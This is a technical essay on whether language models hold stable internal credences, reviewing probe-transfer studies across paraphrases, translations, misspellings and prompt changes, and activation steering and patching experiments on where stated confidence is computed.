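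The result is hard to interpret without two comparisons. Applying the frozen probe to the test questions in wording A shows how much performance it loses just because the questions are new. Fitting a second probe on wording B shows how much information a linear probe can find there. If the second probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the information is present under wording B but encoded differently. If both fail, the information may be weaker, absent, or in a form that linear probes miss.

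### Ranking, value and direction

A probe can transfer in three ways. The *ranking* carries over if the frozen probe puts answers in much the same order under both wordings. Researchers usually check this with AUROC, which is a loose test because it measures only how often right answers score above wrong ones. A probe could have an AUROC of 0.8 under both wordings and still order the right answers quite differently.

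The *value* carries over if each answer gets about the same score under both wordings, as it should if the score is a credence.

The *direction* is the same if the weights of a probe fitted only on wording B point the same way as those of a probe fitted on wording A. The usual measure is cosine similarity, w_A·w_B / (|w_A||w_B|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In this invented example, wording B adds 3 to every total, w·h + b, before the probe converts it to a score. This changes the scores but keeps their ranking the same.

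| Answer | Total under A | Score under A | Total under B | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Right | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

Half the answers are right under each wording, and AUROC is 1 for both, but the average score rises from 0.50 under wording A to 0.90 under wording B. Accepting every answer that scores above 0.5 would mean accepting two answers under wording A and all four under wording B. A new probe for wording B could keep the same weights and lower the constant by 3, so the direction is the same even though the original probe's scores are too high under wording B.

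A probe's ranking can also carry over to another task when the probe directions differ. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's verdict on its own answer. A probe fitted on a task about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, compared with 0.986 for a probe fitted on trivia, although the cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.132. Many dimensions of an activation carry overlapping information, so two probes can use different dimensions to reach similar scores. Low cosine similarity alone is therefore weak evidence against a shared code. Transfer also has to be tested both ways, because the probe fitted on trivia reached an AUROC of only 0.587 on the sentence task.

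If only the ranking carries over, a realist can suppose that the probe's direction mixes the credence with some feature of the wording. Fitting one probe on many wordings should then help by removing that feature from the direction.

### Answers with a new opening

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that a probe fitted on plain answers transferred successfully to reworded ones. The experiment used Qwen2-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each right or wrong answer appeared once on its own and once after each of four openings: "The answer is:", "To be precise", "In other words" and "Simply put". The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on its training questions and 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions.

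The paper attributes the drop to features specific to the rewordings, but the questions changed too. In the paper's main test, which kept the original answers, a probe at the same layer of the same model scored 0.94 on unseen questions. The new openings therefore seem to have barely lowered the score. In the few dimensions that best separated right from wrong answers, the variance between right and wrong answers was also 17 times the variance between wordings of one answer.

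This is a mild test, though. All five forms end with the same words, and the probe reads the last token, so an introductory phrase can affect the activation there only indirectly, through the model's processing of earlier text. The question also stays the same. Although a probe that failed this test would be very fragile, one that passes could still fail when the answer itself is reworded.

### Paraphrase and translation

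In an earlier study, *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) reworded whole statements. They started with facts, such as that Victor Hugo was born in France, and made a false version of each by replacing one item with another of the same kind, such as France with China. For each of eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, they trained a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, to predict from the model's activations whether a statement was true. A language model then wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and about eight remained after the researchers removed duplicates and paraphrases that changed the meaning.

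They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of statements scoring above a chosen threshold that are true, and recall is the share of all true statements that score above it. AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Because half the statements were true, guessing would give about 0.5. AUPRC varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points across sets of paraphrases.

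The scores for individual facts were less stable. Many hardly changed between paraphrases, but some had a standard deviation as high as 0.5, roughly what a fact would get if half its paraphrases scored 0 and half scored 1. The pattern resembles the titanium case, except that it appears in an internal reading. A realist cannot attribute this variation to the readout, because this probe is applied to the statement before anyone asks for a confidence report. But the probe may have learned features of the original phrasing, or some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

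Mahaut and colleagues also translated the statements and applied the English-trained probes without refitting them. AUPRC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 for French and from 0.61 to 0.91 for Polish. They compared the scores for the same fact in different languages using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly. In the models with at least 40 billion parameters, every pair of languages had a correlation above 0.7, and the two Falcon models of that size reached 0.87 to 0.92. These correlations are better evidence than AUPRC alone that the ranking carried over, because they compare scores for the same fact.

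The scores themselves were less consistent across languages, and a statistical test found systematic differences in every model. With more than 13,000 statements, however, even a small shift would be statistically significant.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested answers that the models generated themselves. They used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with questions translated into six languages. They applied a linear probe to a weighted average of the activations from all layers. They fitted the probes for the main experiments on French answers, and also fitted probes on English. The table gives the English results on MKQA, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, with the probe applied to the last token of the answer.

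| Language | Llama 3.1, AUROC | Llama 3.1, ECE | Qwen3, AUROC | Qwen3, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Polish | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Llama's Russian results show that a probe can still rank answers well when its scores are badly calibrated. AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, but the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.52. A probe fitted on Russian had a calibration error of about 0.11, so the activations did contain enough information for a calibrated score.

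Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. Llama answered 38% of the questions correctly in English and 17% in Russian, but this fall of 21 percentage points is less than half the calibration error, so the probe's scores were probably also higher in Russian. Switching to Russian had a different effect on a separate probe, fitted on English exam questions, whose calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.11. A realist who wanted to correct for the language by subtracting a constant would therefore need a different constant for each probe or set of questions.

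Translation also changes more than the wording here, because the model generated a new answer in each language and may be able to recall a fact in English but not in Japanese. Some of the change in score could therefore reflect a real change in credence. A cleaner test would keep the answer's meaning fixed, as Mahaut and colleagues did with their statements.

### Misspellings and unfamiliar text

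Misspellings change many of a question's tokens but not its intended meaning. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested misspelled questions mainly on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each position instead of writing from left to right.

Swapping characters in math word problems cut the model's accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average answer probability fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The answer probability also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575. A probe on the answer's activations, trained on both clean and misspelled prompts, scored 0.720 on the misspelled ones.

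Yadav and colleagues then froze the probe and applied it to other types of error. Its AUROC was 0.740 when letters were replaced by their neighbours on a keyboard, 0.759 when extra characters were added, and only 0.624 when words were missing. It also still worked when prompts had more or fewer swapped letters. Some misspellings changed the numbers in a problem and therefore its meaning, but the probe still scored 0.732 on the 46% of prompts in which every number was unchanged.

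The same frozen probe scored 0.503 on school science questions, no better than guessing. There was a useful signal for those questions, since a probe fitted on them raised AUROC by 0.105 over answer probability. The original direction was therefore stable across most of the misspellings but specific to the task. That specificity counts against uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like state.

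That failure may be due more to the training data than to the model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes fitted only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Fitting on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the models with at least a billion parameters. Many directions can separate right answers from wrong ones in a single set, but most of them may fail on other sets, and training on varied examples rules some of these out.

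A frozen probe also cannot show whether a rewording has moved the information or destroyed it. To find out, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted new probes on the altered text. They tested ten models on true and false statements with misspellings, stray punctuation, odd word order and translations into French and Spanish. The lower the probability a model assigned to the altered text, the worse the new probes separated true statements from false ones. This happened even for exam questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

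So at least some of the information had weakened or become harder for probes to extract. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. But a realist need not expect a credence to survive every change of wording. People who struggle to read a garbled sentence should be less sure whether it is true, and the same could hold for a language model. Rewordings are therefore most useful for testing a shared code when they leave the model's accuracy roughly unchanged.

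The clearest failure on ordinary paraphrases is weak evidence about confidence, because the probes distinguished two differently trained models rather than high confidence from low. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one on right answers and one on wrong ones. Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly, but AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The same direction transferred to exam questions with entirely different wording, with an AUROC above 0.99 in four of the five models, so something other than rewording may explain the failure on paraphrases.

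### The label problem

All of these probes, except Zolfaghari's and those for a model's own verdict, learned from labels that marked answers or statements as right or wrong. Correctness depends on the world, so it is different from a credence, which is a state of the model. The two are hard to tell apart on questions that a model usually gets right, because the model tends to be confident in true answers and doubtful of false ones.

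TruthfulQA separates them. *The Confidence Manifold* compares P(True), the model's own judgement of an answer, with a detector that checks whether an activation is closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. On three ordinary sets of questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 and the detector 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the detector 0.93. (Another comparison in the paper puts P(True) at 0.64 for the same model, still far below the detector.)

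Suppose a language model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and states a confidence of 0.9. On the realist reading, the model's credence helps cause this report, so the credence should be high. A successful correctness probe would give "Sydney" a low score, perhaps 0.1, so it cannot be measuring the credence behind the report. This objection becomes stronger as the probe gets better at scoring misconceptions the model holds confidently.

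A realist might reply that the model privately doubts that Sydney is the capital and repeats the misconception because people often do. But then some other state must produce the confident report, and the realist needs to find that state. The probe may instead have detected another property that correlates with correctness in TruthfulQA, such as whether a sentence sounds like a popular myth. The AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers shows that this signal is robust to new openings, but it doesn't show that the signal is a credence.

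A related problem arises when researchers supply the answers. On easy questions, the model usually would not have chosen the supplied wrong answer, so a probe can do well by detecting whether an answer matches the model's own choice, without measuring how sure the model is. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B chose. One plausible reason for the drop is that the detector could no longer use this shortcut. This could also help explain why the probes in *Shared Doubt* and *Unsure but Certain*, which both used the models' own answers, had lower AUROCs.

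### Labels that would test for a credence

To test for a credence, researchers should train the probe on the model's own confidence. They could measure that confidence under wording A, using P(True), stated confidence or agreement among sampled answers, and fit the probe to predict it. They would then apply the frozen probe under wording B and compare its scores with the model's confidence under that wording, not with whether the answers are correct. The most informative cases are wrong answers in which the model is confident and right answers that it doubts. If the model is sure of the wrong answer "Sydney", for example, a credence probe should give it a high score.

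A probe that tracks the model's uncertainty should be poor at detecting errors on TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* also describes probes trained on semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers are spread over different meanings. These probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is a defect in an error detector, but we would expect it from a probe that tracks uncertainty, because semantic entropy itself had an AUROC of only 0.58 on these questions.

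*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) scores probes against both the truth and the model's own answers, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the task was judging whether statements were true, probes on Llama 3.1 scored 0.94 against the model's answers and 0.86 against the truth. Probes on Gemma 2 scored 0.90 and 0.72. The model's own answers are closer to the labels a realist needs, but a yes-or-no answer does not show whether the underlying state comes in degrees.

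A single confidence report is a noisy label because it partly reflects its wording, which may, for example, lead the model to prefer "95". Averaging over wordings should reduce this noise. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) puts each question into several templates and either averages the model's confidence in the selected answer or counts how often the templates produce that answer. Either figure could serve as a label, but researchers would have to leave wording B out when calculating it, or the probe would be trained on the reports it is supposed to predict.

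The probe should also read a token before the confidence request, such as the post-answer token. A probe that reads a token after the request might only detect the numeral the model is about to write.

### Controls for difficulty and surface wording

A probe may transfer because it tracks how hard a question is, which a good paraphrase doesn't change. The simplest control is a second probe given only the question. Yadav and colleagues ran LLaDA on the prompt alone and got an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.720 for the probe on the answer. Difficulty therefore explains some of the signal, but the answer adds to it.

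Kyriakou and colleagues' results allow the same comparison after transfer to other languages. For Llama in English, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.65 and one on the last token of the answer scored 0.78. When they applied the English probes to Russian, the scores were 0.69 and 0.74. In Japanese, both were 0.64, and for Qwen3 in Russian, both were 0.70. In the last two cases, the answer probe ranked answers no better than the prompt probe, which had no information about the answer given, so after transfer both probes may have tracked mostly question difficulty.

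Comparing rival answers to the same question is a stronger control. With one right and one wrong answer per question, as in the TruthfulQA experiment, a score based only on the question's difficulty would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To test a credence probe, researchers would instead check whether the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers matches the difference in the model's confidence in them.

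Researchers should check whether a probe relies on surface wording. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, so length explains little of the result. Researchers should also fit a baseline on word counts, which can perform as well as a probe on a model's early layers. Negation is a stricter test, because "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" share almost all their words. A credence probe should give similar scores to paraphrases of the first sentence and a very different score to the second.

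## Probes tested under changed instructions

Researchers can keep a statement fixed and change only the instruction around it. A model's credence that Paris is in France should not depend on what a user asks it to do with that sentence. But a new instruction can also give the model a new task, which can change its activations even if its credence stays the same.

### Bare statements and requests for a verdict

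In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted some probes on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and others on the same statements inside a request. The main request consisted of "Is the following correct?", then the statement, then "Answer:". In other versions, they asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, or whether the model could evaluate it.

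Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on statements from nine tasks. Three were simple factual tasks about cities, using plain, negated and paired statements. Three involved counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The last three used equations with one, two or three operations. For each task and prompt, they fitted a linear probe at every layer on the prompt's last token. The labels marked whether the statement was true, so these probes have the same label problem as most of those used on reworded questions and answers.

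In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model tested, the probe directions for bare statements and for requests were almost perpendicular on the simple factual tasks. On counting and arithmetic, the cosine similarity between the two directions was low in the early and middle layers and higher in the last ones. Probes fitted under different requests, however, pointed in much the same direction.

This split matters because a model reports its confidence only when someone requests it. The realist's view requires a state that stays the same between two requests, such as "How sure are you?" and "How likely is that to be right?". If a probe fitted on bare statements fails during a confidence report, the failure may come from adding a request, so it would not show that the model encodes confidence differently when the request is reworded.

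The agreement between requests gives the realist view some support, but every request ended in "Answer:". Some of the agreement may come from that shared ending, so a stricter test would reword the ending too.

### Where in the prompt the direction changes

The bare statements ended in a full stop and the requests in a colon, so the two sets of probes read different tokens. To check whether this difference explained the result, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop. The new directions were closely aligned with the original request directions, especially in later layers, and were just as far from the bare-statement directions as the original ones had been.

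Removing "Answer" altogether had a much larger effect. With only "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. Two other prompts kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." Under these prompts, the directions moved away from those for bare statements, though less than under a request.

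| Text before the statement | Statement comes last | "Answer:" comes last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bare statement, used for comparison | – |
| Nonsense or "Read the following sentence." | – | Low similarity to the bare direction in most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | Close to the bare direction | Lowest similarity, almost perpendicular for simple facts |

Later tokens cannot affect the activation at the statement's full stop, so it is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows. In the full request, the model therefore has one truth direction at the end of the statement, close to the one for the bare statement, and an almost perpendicular one two tokens later, where it is about to reply. The request does not seem to change how the model represents truth at the end of the statement.

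A realist could say that the earlier state is the credence and the later one is a verdict the model computes from it. The later direction may instead only mark the word the model is about to write. Asking for TRUE or FALSE and asking for yes or no gave similar directions, which suggests that the direction marks something more general than one particular word, although a model may encode "yes" and "TRUE" in similar ways.

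Transfer between tasks also supports the idea of a general verdict. At layer 25, a probe fitted on bare single-operation equations ranked simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. With requests, the average rose to 1.00. Probes fitted on two-operation equations transferred only weakly without a request but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the gains appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts. These results don't show that the verdict depends on the earlier state. Researchers could test that by changing the activation at the full stop.

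### What the angle between two probes can show

Llama 3.1's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Almost perpendicular probes therefore look unrelated, but probe weights depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the variable the probe is meant to detect.

In an invented example, an activation has only two coordinates. A true statement raises both by 1 and a false one lowers both by 1, so both coordinates carry the same variable. Each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise. For bare statements, its variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. When a request accompanies the statement, the variances swap.

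The best linear probe divides each coordinate's signal by its noise variance. Its weights are proportional to (9, 1) for bare statements and (1, 9) under the request, which gives

cosine similarity = (9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (√82 × √82) = 18/82 ≈ 0.22

The bare-statement probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on bare statements and 0.70 under the request, where a newly fitted probe would again reach 0.93. If the larger variance is 100 instead of 9, the cosine similarity falls to 0.02 and the bare-statement probe's AUROC under the request falls to 0.56. The activations still contain only one variable, so neither a low cosine similarity nor a failed transfer proves that there are two.

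Poulis and colleagues' arithmetic results resemble the milder case. When they applied the probes for bare equations under the request, AUROC fell but did not collapse. The largest fall was for single-operation equations at layer 12, where the probe had reached only about 0.65 on bare equations. Results on the factual tasks were less stable. AUROC dropped sharply at particular layers for plain and negated city statements and was consistently much lower for counting.

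Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, report that probes fitted on plain statements generalized to question answering. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker than transfer to logical variations of the statements. The questions also covered new subjects, so the change in format may not explain the weaker transfer.

A high cosine similarity can also mislead. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how often two names, such as Paris and France, occur together when the prompt is a bare statement, but tracks whether the model is about to output "yes" when the prompt adds a request. Plain true statements score high on both variables, so both probes put all their weight on that coordinate and their cosine similarity is 1, although they detect different variables.

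Negated statements would distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects how often two names occur together. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but the two names rarely occur together. Poulis and colleagues found a case of this kind in layers 4 to 10, where probes fitted on plain city statements separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Two such probes could have exactly the same direction even if neither detected truth.

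Cosine similarity is therefore most useful alongside transfer tests and examples where the candidate variables differ. This also applies when comparing other directions, such as those for accuracy and stated confidence.

### How a prompt transforms activations

The two-coordinate example changes only the noise. A prompt can also move the signal itself. Suppose a request turns each activation h into Mh + b, where b is a fixed shift and M is an invertible matrix that mixes the coordinates. A probe with weights w on the original activations then has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights

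w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w

The two probes rank every statement identically, and their totals differ only by a constant. If the prompt only shifts the activations, w′ equals w. Mixing can turn w′ far from w, and the original probe then fails even though the activations still contain all the information. If every rewording of a request applies roughly the same M, the probes fitted under those rewordings should point in the same direction, as Poulis and colleagues' probes did.

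Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, estimated such transformations in three language models and three models that also take images. They ran the same texts or images under two prompts and fitted maps from one set of activations to the other. A simple shift explained the largest share of the change, but the map also had to mix coordinates to come close to reproducing how the second prompt arranged the texts or images relative to one another. A more flexible nonlinear map added comparatively little.

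In one test, Cheng and Kriegeskorte used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 1,920 short stories. They changed the prompt from "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?" and also wrote three rewordings of the emotion question. They fitted a map using one rewording, then used other stories to test how well it predicted activations under the original emotion question. Except in the earliest layers, its predictions were almost as good as those of a map fitted on the original wording. With an image model and questions about artistic style, this held mainly in the deeper layers.

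The change a prompt causes thus seems to depend more on the request's meaning than on its exact words. But the requests concerned emotion and style, and the measure of success covers the whole activation, of which a truth direction can be a small part. In Poulis and colleagues' data, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations for plain city statements and 1% for single-operation equations. A map could therefore predict nearly everything else in the activation and still miss a change in the credence.

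### Probes borrowed from another model

An experiment designed for another purpose helps show whether a probe fails under a new prompt because the signal is gone or only because the probe weights it wrongly. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) wanted to fit a probe on one model and use it on another. They described each activation by its angles to the activations for 300 reference questions, called anchors. The resulting 300 numbers correspond from model to model, even when the models differ in size.

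Bakker and Louizos used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from three collections, each in a two-option and a four-option version. Their probes read the last token before the model answered. They fitted the probes under a standard prompt, then applied them unchanged under a minimal prompt that dropped the instruction to reply with only a letter.

The borrowed probes in the table come from what Bakker and Louizos call calibrated transfer, in which they chose which model to borrow from by testing each candidate probe on the other available models. "Calibrated" here refers to this selection, not to the probes' scores.

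| Probe for the correct option | Mean AUROC, standard prompt | Change under minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.934 | −0.111 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.937 | −0.081 |
| Anchored probe, borrowed | 0.896 | about 0.011 |

Under the minimal prompt, the borrowed probes therefore did better on average than probes fitted on the model itself. Both kinds were applied to the same models and the same prompt, so most of the information about the correct option must have remained after the instructions changed. The same-model probes did worse mainly because of how they weighted that information.

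These probes predict which option is correct, and a second set predicts which option the model will pick. The second set had an almost perfect AUROC under the standard prompt and mostly lost no more than a few hundredths under the minimal one. Neither set was fitted to predict confidence, so the results concern how stable the model's answers and its information about correctness are.

Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that the strongest same-model probes rely on brittle features, which predict the correct option only in one model and under one style of prompt. A probe borrowed from another model would already have lost the benefit of those features, so a new prompt would make it only slightly worse.

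If so, borrowed probes should start with lower scores, and on average they do, by 0.041. But nearly all of that gap comes from the two versions of TruthfulQA, where it is 0.16 and 0.07. On the other four question sets the gap is at most 0.006, so features peculiar to one model could have added almost nothing to the scores there. TruthfulQA could account for the whole average fall of 0.081 only if AUROC dropped by about 0.24 on each of its two versions.

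The explanation could still hold if the probes gave weight to unnecessary features. In the two-coordinate example, both coordinates carry the same signal, but the probe fitted on bare statements relies on the first and performs worse when that coordinate becomes noisy. A probe might perform almost as well under the original prompt without a brittle feature, but keeping that feature could make it perform much worse under a new prompt.

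The comparison uses only the borrowed probes that worked best across models, which may have favoured robust probes, whereas the same-model average includes all six. Since each borrowed probe is also a same-model probe for the model it came from, a fairer test would apply each selected probe to its own model under the minimal prompt. If it still lost about 0.08 there but not on other models, selection could not explain the difference.

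### Reasoning instructions and added premises

After some changes of instruction, even probes fitted for the new prompt can work less well. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, had two models answer science and common-sense questions directly, with a one-sentence explanation, or after longer reasoning. Asking for reasoning did not lower the models' accuracy, but it often made it harder for probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Probes generally did worst with one-sentence explanations, and longer reasoning recovered part of the loss.

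Srey and colleagues suggest that short explanations add stock phrases that contain little information about whether the answer is right. The explanation also moves the answer later and gives the model more text to process before answering. So researchers testing a rewording should check that it changes neither the form of the response nor the accuracy of the answers.

Adding a premise is different because it can supply evidence. If a user first writes that the government has moved from one city to another, a model should become less sure that the first city is the capital. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before the statement a probe was judging. The probes generally responded to this context, as a measure of credence should, but they often also responded to context that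 should have been irrelevant to the statement's truth.

That second result is harder for the realist to explain, because the readout cannot shift an internal reading. The probe's direction may mix the credence with features of the surrounding text, or irrelevant text may change the credence itself. If irrelevant text does change it, one state could still lie behind the model's reports, but it would be a poor credence.

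Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's activation along the probe's direction and checked whether the later statement's activation moved the same way. Their results suggest that the direction is one of the causal routes by which the model takes context into account. Decoding alone can't show causation, but they measured the effect on another internal state, not on a confidence report.

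## Patching experiments on where stated confidence comes from

A probe can predict a model's confidence from activations that have no effect on the confidence the model states. Suppose a model computes its confidence at one token, and several later tokens hold copies of the result that no later computation uses. A probe would succeed at each of those tokens, but changing a copy would not change the stated confidence.

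*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such a case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the objects' activations, but patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe doesn't show that an activation is irrelevant either.

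A single probe can also combine information that affects the model's behaviour with information that doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into simpler parts, called features, and ranked them both by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Changing the features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. A shared subset affected both.

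*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used five kinds of intervention to find out which activations affect stated confidence.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when the prompt requests it, by going back to the question and the answer. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at a nearby token and retrieves it when the prompt requests the model's confidence.

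Cached retrieval fits the realist view better, because a state that exists before the request cannot depend on the request's wording and so could be the common mediator that view requires. If the model instead computed its confidence anew for each request, there might be no such state.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model first answered the questions, usually in a few tokens. Kumaran and colleagues then showed it each question with its answer in a new prompt and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. They converted each label to the midpoint of its range, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely". The model answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its labels had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

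The patching experiments focused on two positions. One is the post-answer token, which here is the line break directly after the answer. The other is the colon that ends the prompt, just before the model gives its label. The controls were the token directly after the post-answer token and a colon earlier in the request.

### Steering

Kumaran and colleagues computed a confidence direction by taking the model's average activation for 25 answers it had labelled "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 it had labelled "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones, as most of the probes in earlier experiments may do.

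They scaled this vector to 3% of the length of the activations at each layer, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added or subtracted it at one layer and one position. They used 200 new questions for each combination, half with high labels and half with low. The average confidence before steering was 0.55.

Steering the post-answer token markedly raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering the final colon had its largest effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering either control position had no effect. The effect appears at the post-answer token several layers before it appears at the final colon, where the model produces its label, which is consistent with cached retrieval.

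Steering also worked at the answer's last token, but Kumaran and colleagues set that position aside because its activation has to represent the answer as well as any judgement about it. Steering at the colon just before the answer had no significant effect, so the model's stated confidence doesn't seem to depend on an estimate of difficulty formed by that point. The model could still estimate difficulty later from the question's tokens.

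Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept activations within the normal range, but this is only partly true of steering. At the post-answer token, activations for different questions nearly always have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Steered activations had a similarity to their originals of 0.999 at strength 2, but only 0.992 to 0.994 at strength 5. Equally large changes at the control token had no effect, which is better evidence against general disruption.

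Other experiments support the steering result. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence rose roughly linearly with steering strength on several question sets. In another study by Kumaran's group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering confidence changed how often Gemma declined to answer.

### Restoring one activation

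Steering shows that a position can influence the model's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues removed the information about the answer and then restored it at one position to measure how much of the model's usual confidence that position could supply.

They took 200 questions on which the model had been highly confident and replaced the input for each answer token with an average over 100 other questions. The model's confidence then fell to the lowest label. Next, they copied a single activation from the undamaged run into the damaged one, leaving everything else damaged, and calculated

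recovery = (patched − damaged) / (undamaged − damaged) × 100%

At layer 25, where the effect peaked, restoring the post-answer token recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token had essentially no effect (−1.4%). If average confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.27.

Restoring the activation at the final colon recovered nearly everything, but only after layer 30. This is expected, because the model computes its label directly from the last layer's activation at that position.

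Kumaran and colleagues attribute the partial recovery to the damage that remained everywhere else. Most of the information may instead normally reach the report by a route that bypasses the post-answer token. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The amount recovered also depends on what the model has to report. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma had to say whether its answer was correct, and the same kind of damage almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the post-answer token at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability.

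### Replacing an activation with an average

Restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to produce some of the effect. To test whether it is necessary, Kumaran and colleagues left the prompt intact and replaced one activation with the average of 100 others, 50 from high-confidence questions and 50 from low-confidence ones. They repeated this for 400 questions at each layer and position.

At the post-answer token, the replacement partly disrupted the reports, most strongly at layer 25. At the final colon, the disruption began to rise after layer 30. Replacing the control token had no effect.

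Kumaran and colleagues argue that the average doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". But because the two groups were the same size, the overall average lies halfway between the two group averages along any direction. If the model's later layers use a confidence direction like the one found by steering, substituting the average should push reports towards the middle of the scale.

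This test measured how often the label changed and how strongly the model preferred its original label. Neither measure shows whether the new labels were closer to the middle of the scale. A shift towards the middle would be evidence of a graded state, while scattered labels would suggest general disruption.

The error-detection experiment shows one token position compensating for a replaced activation at another. Replacing the activation at the post-answer token alone had no effect at any layer. Replacing the one at the last answer token alone severely reduced the model's performance, which recovered in later layers. Replacing both did more damage. At layer 27, the model's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 1.17 in a normal run, 0.82 with the answer token replaced, and 0.31 with both replaced. The two positions therefore seem to hold some of the same information.

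### Swapping activations between questions

Restoring the post-answer activation may restore information about which answer the model gave, and later layers could use that information to evaluate the answer again. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues moved activations between different questions.

The researchers copied the post-answer activation from a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence question, and vice versa. For comparison, they swapped activations between questions with similar confidence. They used 400 receiving questions of each kind. Only 221 low-confidence questions were available, so some appeared more than once. They matched the lengths of the questions and answers so that length differences could not explain the result.

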